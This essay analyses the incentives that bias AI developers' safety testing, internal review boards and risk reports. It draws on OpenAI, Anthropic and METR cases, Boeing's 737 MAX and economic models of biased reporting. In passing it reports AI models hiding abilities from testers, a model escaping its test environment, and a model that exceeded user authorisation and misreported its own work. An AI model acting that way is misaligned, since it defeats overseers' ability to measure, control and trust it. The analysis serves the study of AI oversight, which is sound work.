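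A complete record of test results can also encourage strategic ignorance. If every alarming result reaches the approver, a developer has a reason to avoid exploratory tests, which often find dangers nobody had thought to test for. An approver could reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by requiring a certain amount of open-ended testing.

### A minimum effort in testing

Minimum standards for elicitation deal with strategic ignorance more directly. An approver could require testers to use tools, written reasoning and repeated attempts, and to spend a set number of days trying to improve the model's score. This would have caught the missing techniques that Anthropic admitted to in 2024. But methods improve quickly, so a list of required techniques will soon be out of date. A developer can also meet a quota of days with its least experienced staff, and testers may do no more than the minimum.

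An approver could check the testers' skill by giving them a model trained to hide a known ability and seeing how much of that ability they recover. This is more work for the approver, but it measures what the testers achieve rather than how many days they spend. It would not prove that they could find an ability hidden in some other way.

The approver could also remove the advantage of weak testing by adding a larger margin for uncertainty when testing is less thorough. Suppose light testing typically misses 15 points and thorough testing misses 2. The approver adds 20 points to a lightly tested score and 2 to a thoroughly tested one. The careless developer that measured 65 is then treated as an 85, and the thorough one that measured 78 is treated as an 80. A developer whose model has a true level of 66 gets a 71 if it tests lightly and a 66 if it tests thoroughly, so with a threshold of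 70 it needs thorough testing to get approval. Unlike the flat ten-point correction, this margin doesn't penalise a developer that tests thoroughly.

The margin has to be larger than the shortfall from light testing, or the developer will still gain by testing less. Nobody knows that shortfall precisely for a new model, and it may grow as models get better at hiding what they can do. If the approver overestimates it, some harmless models from small developers that can't afford thorough testing will be delayed. That delay does harm, but it is easier to correct than a dangerous release because the developer can test again.

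## Review by a company's own safety board

Agreed tests and complete records only help if somebody reads them closely and is willing to refuse a release. At most developers, the first reviewers are colleagues of the people who built the model. They can see raw results, question the testers and start work months before a release, which is hard for an outsider. But the company pays them, and they answer to executives who want to release the model.

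### Who reviews a model and who can overrule them

OpenAI's chief executive or a designee appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company's leadership to decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by withholding its advice.

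OpenAI's directors can reverse the leadership's decision. Their Safety and Security Committee can also review decisions and demand reports, but those reports come from the leadership. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it in 2025. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary a role in overseeing risk in the EU.

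Any OpenAI employee can report a possible breach of the *Preparedness Framework*. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. This lets a tester check whether the group's conclusion matches what happened in the tests.

The OpenAI staff who assess catastrophic risks now work under separate leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times described this as the end of the Preparedness team, but OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Either way, the experts on each danger depend on the same superior's opinion of their work.

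The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* require a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a capability threshold. The bodies involved include a Responsibility and Safety Council, which two senior executives chaired in 2025, and an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. Google publishes little about who can overrule these councils or how it chooses their members.

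At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive. In 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the role. It also adopted a procedure that lets staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a director if the complaint is about that officer.

### Why staff may shade a report without being told to

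Executives can get a low estimate without asking for one. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains why. In his model, a worker investigates a question and reports the answer to a manager. The manager wants the truth but can't verify the report, so she compares it with her own impression and rewards the worker when the two agree. If the worker has some idea of her impression, he does best to move his report towards it.

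Suppose an analyst's tests put a model's dangerous ability at 80, and the analyst gathers from meetings that the chief executive thinks it is about 60. The tests, the executive's impression and the analyst's reading of that impression each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and there is no other information. The executive may know something useful, so the analyst's best estimate of the true level is about 73, while the best estimate of the executive's opinion is about 67. If stricter safeguards are required above 70, an analyst who wants to agree with the executive will report that the model doesn't need them, even though the analyst's best estimate of the true level is above the threshold.

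The executive would learn most from the analyst's original figure of 80, which she could weigh against her own view. If he had no idea what she thought, 80 would also be his best guess at her opinion, and he would report it. He shades the figure because he knows what she believes, even though the executive in this example would prefer an honest report.

A company could reduce the incentive to understate risk by making employees' pay depend less on their boss's opinion. But Prendergast showed that employees then have less reason to investigate carefully. In model testing, reports would be more honest but based on weaker elicitation of the model's capabilities.

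The theory doesn't predict that staff will understate risk in every company. If the chief executive fears an AI model, staff who want to agree will overstate its danger. Many AI safety researchers also took their jobs because they worry about these risks, and they can easily find work elsewhere, so a superior's approval may matter less to them than to most employees. But if an executive has already promised investors or customers a release date, everyone knows the executive wants to hear that the model is safe to release.

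### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had a different failure early on, when a model didn't go through review at all. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one.

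Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval. According to Hagey, nobody told OpenAI's directors, and one of them learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting. Microsoft at first denied the story when Kevin Roose reported it in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). It then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of the model before the safety board reviewed them, and said the safety board approved them later.

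Hagey describes another episode from 2023. Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the joint board's review. When Murati asked the top lawyer, he didn't know where Altman had got that idea.

Some of these accounts come from people who had fallen out with Altman, and he may have misunderstood what the board or the lawyers had decided. The India test is the best supported, because Microsoft confirmed it. In that case, the company didn't submit the model for review and the directors had no routine way to notice, so the review process could fail even if every risk estimate was accurate.

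OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety. Even so, the episode shows how hard it can be for directors to use their formal power against a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

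### When a rival releases a risky model

OpenAI's framework also lets it lower the safeguards it requires in an area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

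There is a reasonable argument for letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. If criminals can already use the rival's model to plan an attack, keeping OpenAI's model away from them prevents little harm. But the rule lets the least careful company set the minimum for everyone. If OpenAI requires safeguards worth 80 on some scale and a rival with an equally capable model stops at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be the more protective of the two. A second model also adds some risk of its own, since it may have different weaknesses. OpenAI itself would judge how much risk its model adds and whether its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

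Requiring a public announcement is valuable because it would let critics challenge the decision. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require an announcement for that. A reviewer who wants to approve a release can therefore argue that the danger already exists elsewhere, without disputing the model's test results.

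Competition doesn't always lead a company to copy its least cautious rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures made slowing down unnecessary. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so OpenAI could have cited Anthropic's policy as a reason to continue.

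### What OpenAI stopped in August and September 2026

OpenAI's August pause is some of the best evidence that a company will accept significant delays for safety. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that, for two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer. On 28 August, after introducing new safety requirements, OpenAI restarted a large run but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

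OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety, which Fortune (2026) reported was the first time it had done so. Its *Preparedness Framework* had committed it to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, but continued some of its training under new controls. Whether this met the commitment depends on whether the controls were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work.

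OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, so the pause is better evidence that the company responds to visible accidents than that its review finds dangers beforehand. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that another model had escaped its test environment, and the company paused training again, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to testing the approval process itself. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to release it the following month in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor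 on two alignment tests. One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done.

A justified refusal is strong evidence that an internal board sometimes refuses models, but weaker evidence about the models it approved. Suppose a fifth of the models that reach a company's review are too dangerous to release. A strict reviewer stops 90% of these, a lenient one stops 30%, and neither stops a safe model. An outsider who initially considers both kinds of reviewer equally likely should put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of strict after seeing one justified refusal. The outsider's estimate of the chance that another approved model is too dangerous then falls from about 9% to 6%. It would be 2% if the outsider were certain that the reviewer was strict.

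A lenient reviewer would also tend to refuse approval when refusal does the company little commercial harm. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI already had a leading product, and shelving its successor probably harmed the business less than shelving GPT-6 Astra would have. Paying customers would also have disliked the successor's faults, which were exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work. An honest estimate is harder to get when the model is a large commercial advance and the danger is mostly to third parties.

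GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on those two tests, but the comparison doesn't show whether it did well enough. To judge that, an outsider would need both models' scores and the standard OpenAI had set beforehand. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, also welcomed the decision and asked for independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

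### Staff fears about unreleased models

Two months later, some people inside the companies doubted that the gates would stop unsafe releases. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

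Anonymous sources are not a representative sample, because worried employees have more reason than contented ones to speak to a reporter. We can't tell from the report what share of the staff agrees with the sources. But some of them had seen evidence that outsiders couldn't, and their accounts suggest that an official risk estimate may leave out a lot of internal disagreement. An approver should therefore want to know whether the people who tested a model would release it.

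The report also contains some evidence in the companies' favour. They had not released these models, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Some insiders wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently. That would remove the risk of public misuse, but approval before public release would then not apply to those models. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that companies often run models internally before much safety testing and without the usual safeguards, as Gioino reported.

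### Boeing employees who approved for the regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX suggests that giving a company's own staff official duties may not solve the problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough people to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing chose, paid and managed about 1,500 of these employees, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised their work.

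The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It did so on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for about 18 months and published its findings in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

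Boeing learned in a 2012 simulator test that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. One of them also knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft whose sensor-disagreement warning didn't work, and didn't report that either. In 2016 another raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS, but the concerns didn't lead to adequate changes and never reached the FAA.

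Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while the aircraft was being certified. The committee obtained the results, in which 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Because many of the people who might have complained were afraid to, a low number of complaints would have been poor evidence that there was little pressure. The figures don't show that 39% approved something they thought unsafe.

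Boeing also had a strong financial incentive to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In 2013 its staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and more training. A developer whose model is just above a capability threshold has a similar incentive.

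Delegation doesn't always fail. The FAA had relied on industry employees for decades while flying became extremely safe, and those employees knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did. The FAA was also susceptible to pressure. The committee found that its managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other safety questions. But Boeing's authorised employees had a formal duty to the government, whereas the members of an AI company's safety board usually work only for the company. If a legal duty didn't get the bad news disclosed at Boeing, a company's promise to listen to its own advisers is unlikely to do so reliably.

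### How to make internal review harder to ignore

After the crashes, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that required the FAA to approve the company employees who act for it, protected their right to contact the agency directly and prohibited interference with their work. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reorganised the system and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and the order of layoffs.

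To make the chair of its safety board independent of the executives, an AI company would need to have outside directors choose the chair, set the chair's pay and approve any dismissal. However, an independent chair may hear less from the engineers and understand the model less well. One solution is a board that mixes ordinary employees with a few members whose careers don't depend on the chief executive.

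Prendergast's argument also suggests that board members could, with little effort, each write down an estimate before hearing what the executives or the other members think. In the earlier example, an analyst who doesn't know the executive's view has no reason to move away from 80. Averaging five members' opinions after a discussion wouldn't correct the problem, because all five would have heard the same hint. Private estimates work less well when the chief executive has already announced a release date, but they still show how much the members disagreed before settling on a common figure.

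A written dissent keeps disagreement within the board on the record. If four members rate a model's risk at 65 and one rates it at 80, an approver who sees only the majority's figure learns nothing about the objection. Investigators can also see from the dissent that the company had been warned, which makes understating the risk riskier for the executives. But members may keep quiet if the executives who decide promotions can see who dissented. The company could give the names to the directors and only the arguments to the executives.

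A second internal team assigned to attack the case for release has a professional reason to find problems. Anthropic already has colleagues criticise its risk assessments. Such a team can examine evidence that the company would never show an outsider, and it can begin well before the release date. It needs a different manager from the people who wrote the case, or both teams will try to satisfy the same person. The company should judge the team's work partly by whether later tests confirm the flaws it found, so that its pay doesn't depend entirely on a superior's opinion. The team may still raise many trivial faults to look productive.

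Reporting directly to the directors is probably the most valuable of these changes, because the others fail if the executives can keep the results to themselves. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could send its full recommendation and any dissents to the Safety and Security Committee when it sends them to the leadership. The committee should also get a list of every model in use, including tests by partners and models that haven't gone through review. With such a list, the directors would not have had to learn about the India test from a chance conversation.

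Directors would need technical help and time to read this material before a launch, and they would have to be willing to act on it. Delaying one release should be easier than dismissing a chief executive, and a fixed rule could make it easier still. For example, a launch could wait a week whenever a member of the safety board dissents in writing, unless the directors approve an earlier release. Some of those weeks would be wasted on mistaken objections, but executives could no longer release a model before the directors had heard the objection.

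## Separating the risk report from the release decision

Independent directors and written dissents can protect an honest estimate once somebody has made it, but the people making the estimate still know that a high figure could block the release. Another approach is for the developer to describe the risk in one document and decide on the release separately, so that a high estimate doesn't automatically block it. Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026, and its first two risk reports give some evidence of how well this works.

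### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each requiring particular safeguards against misuse and theft. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause its development and release. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company to holding back any potentially catastrophic model until safeguards made the risk acceptable.

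In 2023 the promise had an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, conclude that the promise was always conditional in principle. They also think Anthropic gave people the impression that it was binding and didn't correct them.

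Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise. The company still commits to some safeguards whatever its competitors do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. More expensive measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic replaced the promise with risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It also committed to matching a competitor's better safeguards when it could do so at a similar cost.

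Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The first was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The second, discussed in the sections above, was that a threshold that triggers a pause gives the company an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed it.

### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

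Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a blog post about the change that there was "enormous" pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He also wrote that nobody had made an unreasonable call as a result.

This is unusually direct evidence, because companies rarely admit that their safety judgements are under commercial pressure. But Karnofsky was also defending a change that he had led, and the change looks better if the old incentives were bad. His assurance about unreasonable calls is weaker evidence, because the estimates could have been too low even if it is true. Banks understated their risk mostly through individually defensible choices, and a dozen reasonable calls that all favour release can bias an estimate as much as one unreasonable call.

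The old policy didn't always lead to the convenient conclusion. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. The protections had taken a lot of work to build, but they were ready by then, so admitting this didn't force a pause. The policy would have faced a harder test if the protections had still been a year away.

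### The case against the change

Critics reply that when Anthropic removed the incentive to understate risk, it also removed the consequence of a high risk estimate. The threshold was meant to stop a dangerous model, and an accurate estimate was only a means to that end. Under the new policy, Anthropic can conclude in a published report that the risk is unacceptably high and explain why it is going ahead anyway, without breaking any promise. Williams and Freund expect such a report to provoke a much weaker reaction than a broken promise to pause would have.

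The critics also think a promise means little if the company drops it just before it would constrain the company. Some people had relied on this one when they decided whether to work for Anthropic or defend it in public. They had expected the company to refine its safeguards as it learned more, but few expected it to remove the condition that made those safeguards matter. If Anthropic could rewrite the old policy once it became hard to keep, it can do the same to the new one. Other developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

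Finally, a binding rule should create pressure. If nobody at Anthropic had felt any pressure to find that the models fell short, the promise would have had no force. But the people under pressure also did the measuring. Anthropic could have dealt with this distortion by keeping the pause and having somebody else do the measuring. This seems to me the critics' best argument, although in early 2026 Anthropic maintained that no well-established organisation existed to do such work.

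Karnofsky has answered some of this by saying that he always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he valued such commitments mainly as a model for regulation, which now looks less likely than it did in 2023. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing danger, even when that was false. They would rather a company be honest about what it will do. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they think the overall effect depends on how the company carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

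Much of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic would have kept its promise and whether anyone will use the reports. In an invented example, 100 models over the years are dangerous enough to justify a pause:

| | Promise to pause | Risk reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Models the company reports honestly | 40 | 80 |
| Models it then pauses | 20 | 8 |
| Models it reports honestly and releases anyway | 20 | 72 |

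The public learns about twice as many dangerous models, but the company stops 12 fewer of them. Suppose outsiders would have stopped none under the old policy. The change then makes the world safer only if outsiders now stop more than 12 of the 72 models that the company discloses and releases, or more than one in six. Few governments have the power to stop a release, so candour does less good today than it would with a regulator able to act on it. But if the company would never have paused a release under the old policy, the change gives the public more information with no loss of safety.

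### What an uncheckable report can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed how much a reader can learn from a sender with a stake in the reader's decision. They studied what economists call cheap talk, which is messages that the reader can't verify and that involve no direct expense or penalty for the sender. The reader can learn from such messages only to the extent that the two sides' interests align.

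Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows it. The approver wants the level of precaution to equal the risk. The developer pays for the precautions, so it wants the level to be 10 points lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual level of precaution and the level it wants.

Exact reports can't work here because, if the approver believed every figure, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50, and the approver would soon stop believing the figures. But the developer can credibly send one of two vague messages, "low" for a risk below 70 and "high" for a risk above it. The approver responds to "low" with the average precaution for that range, 35, and to "high" with 85. A developer whose risk is exactly 70 would like a precaution of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it doesn't mind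 which message it sends. At any other risk, the developer prefers the response to the true message, so it has no reason to lie.

The number of risk categories the developer can credibly report depends on how much the two sides disagree about the right level of precaution. If the developer wants precautions to be *b* points lower than the approver does, each category has to be 4*b* points narrower than the one below it.

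| How much less precaution the developer wants | Most informative set of credible reports |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0–36, 36–64, 64–84, 84–96, 96–100 |
| 10 points | 0–70, 70–100 |
| 25 points or more | None: every report is uninformative |

This supports Anthropic's reasoning. If a high estimate no longer leads to a pause, the company has less reason to want readers to think the risk is low, and it can credibly tell them more. The table also suggests that readers should treat reassuring and alarming reports differently. The categories are widest at the low end, so "low" covers a wide range of possible risk levels, while an admission of high risk is more precise because the developer would have preferred not to make it.

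But the company's interests also depend on how the report's readers respond. If legislators or customers demand a delay when the risk estimate is high, the company's interests diverge from theirs again, and its reports will probably become vaguer. Removing the pause therefore makes a report more honest mainly to the extent that nobody else uses the report to force a delay.

Crawford and Sobel assume that people are not reluctant to lie, though the experiments on budgets suggest that many are. They also assume that nobody can check the message. A reviewer who can examine the evidence behind an estimate can learn much more than these categories allow, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026.

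### The first two risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026 with the new policy. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. When METR reviewed that part of the report in May, it agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

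The argument also had a more basic gap, because Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, and METR pointed out that AI could speed research up substantially long before then. METR would probably have rejected the rating if it had only had the report's evidence. It accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any important field.

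The missing answer is a small mistake and could easily be an honest one, but it shows that removing the pause didn't make the report careful. Even without an automatic penalty for a high estimate, an accurate estimate still takes effort, and the new policy gives a company little extra reason to make that effort.

Anthropic's second report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July, and raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR staff reviewed the new rating in October and thought it was probably right (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A computer security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts a second increase, for known types of chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic also revised its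 view of an earlier period.

That revision followed the discovery of a gap in the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had not been running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that it had once let unmonitored agents work with access to sensitive resources.

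The report also revealed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic didn't plan to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, a released model. An approval gate at public release would never have covered Model 2, and outsiders might not have known it existed.

These disclosures are the best evidence for the new design. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had been sceptical of risk reports, changed his mind after reading this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, and that he was slightly reassured, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. Outsiders can't check that assumption from the report. Every rating in August was also still "low" or better, so Anthropic has not yet had to publish a rating that would make releasing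 a model hard to defend.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report's section on automated research was a harder test because the estimate was very close to Anthropic's threshold, which is roughly that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more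 informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it regards as an early warning.

No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. If Anthropic was right that its figure was probably too high, and the best estimate was 1.87, the chance is still about one in three. METR's later estimates were at least as uncertain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast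 as it had before late 2025, but as Brinsa recounts, neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would have surprised them.

The public sentence therefore gave Anthropic's central estimate accurately but misled readers about its uncertainty. It left out the possibility that the figure was higher, which mattered most to a reader who wanted to know whether the company had crossed the threshold. Under the definition used here, this is a mild case of understatement by selection. A disinterested analyst with the same evidence would have written something like "about two, and possibly more".

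Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep some details private, since rivals could use them to speed up their own research. But "about two" would hardly have helped a rival more than "not yet two". Staff may also have simplified a complicated passage without thinking about the threshold. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly warned that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which he probably would not have done if the company had wanted to hide the trend.

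Still, the summary favoured the company, even though crossing the threshold no longer triggered a pause. Crossing it required Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, but would also have attracted headlines and questions from regulators and undermined the case that Anthropic could safely continue. A company still has something to gain by staying just below a threshold it has announced in advance, because crossing it is newsworthy even when there is no formal consequence. Dropping the pause therefore made *B* smaller, but not zero.

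The private version is more encouraging. Anthropic told METR plainly that it might have exceeded the threshold, and it had agreed to share unredacted reports with ordinary staff as well. Its candour seems to have depended on the audience. METR could already see the underlying figures, so a more confident summary would not have misled it.

### A moving threshold

Anthropic had changed this threshold before reaching it. Until February 2026, the company had two thresholds for automated research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic then had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, defined as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year.

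Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold and dropped the requirement to make the affirmative case, although Anthropic still recommends that the industry produce a strong argument at that point. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, which had admitted earlier that month that it was becoming hard to rule out the lower threshold for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then reworded the remaining threshold. It lists three further versions of its policy between early April and late May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week before the August report's cut-off date. Under the July wording, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible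 cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

The new wording makes the threshold harder to cross in one way and easier in two others. Suppose progress averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, but reached 13 in its fastest sustained period before AI helped much. The old threshold would be 20 points a year and the new one 26, so progress could be 30% faster before a company crossed it. But Anthropic can now cross the threshold if it expects the acceleration, even before its results show it, and automation only has to be a plausible cause. Mowshowitz found the wording harder to parse but acceptable. He was more concerned about the threshold for new biological weapons, which Anthropic had narrowed to models that could substitute for scarce human expertise.

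He also expects companies to find a way around any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses. He accepts that developers must sometimes be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they would never write a strict one. But he thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, particularly when a model is already close to the threshold, and should sometimes keep following a rule even after they have come to think it is mistaken. The February change fits the pattern of loosening under pressure better than the later rewording, because it removed the threshold that Anthropic was about to reach.

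Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the reworded threshold. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in early November it had warned investors in a filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, four days after Cotra's conclusion, the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, agreeing with her at least in part. The company based this determination on its overall pace and on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this uncertain.

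A defender of version 3.0 could call this the new policy's main success, since the company declared that it had crossed a major threshold less than three months after reporting that it had not. It might not have done so if the declaration had led to a pause, but other factors could also explain the declaration. METR had published its doubts five days earlier, and a company that misleads investors risks being sued. Rapid, AI-driven progress is also a danger to the public but attracts many potential shareholders, so Anthropic had a reason to report more acceleration in that document as well as a reason to report less.

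By comparison, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical while its policy still required a halt if safeguards were inadequate. This suggests that dropping the pause requirement isn't the only way to get a candid report, but one admission from each company is very little evidence, and OpenAI made its own after a serious breach.

### Making each point cost a little

An approver can make a developer's obligations grow steadily with the reported risk, rather than choosing between a pause and no consequence. At low levels, the developer might only have to monitor more of the model's use. At higher levels, the developer would add outside testing, limit access to fewer users or wait longer before release.

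Suppose that crossing a score of 100 costs a developer $300 million. A developer at 101 saves $300 million by taking one point off its estimate. If each point costs $3 million instead, the same understatement saves only $3 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine needed to deter it falls from $3 billion to $30 million.

Under a steady scale the developer can save money by taking off more points, so the approver also has to consider larger understatements, which are easier to detect. Suppose the chance of detecting an understatement of *s* points is *s*²/400, which is 0.25% for one point and 25% for ten, and the fine is $500 million. The expected fine is then $1.25 million times *s*².

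- With a single threshold at 100, a developer *d* points above it gains by understating as long as 1.25*d*² is less than 300. This is true up to about 15 points, so every model from 101 to 115 gets a score of 100.
- With a cost of $3 million per point, the most profitable understatement is 1.2 points, whatever the model's true score.

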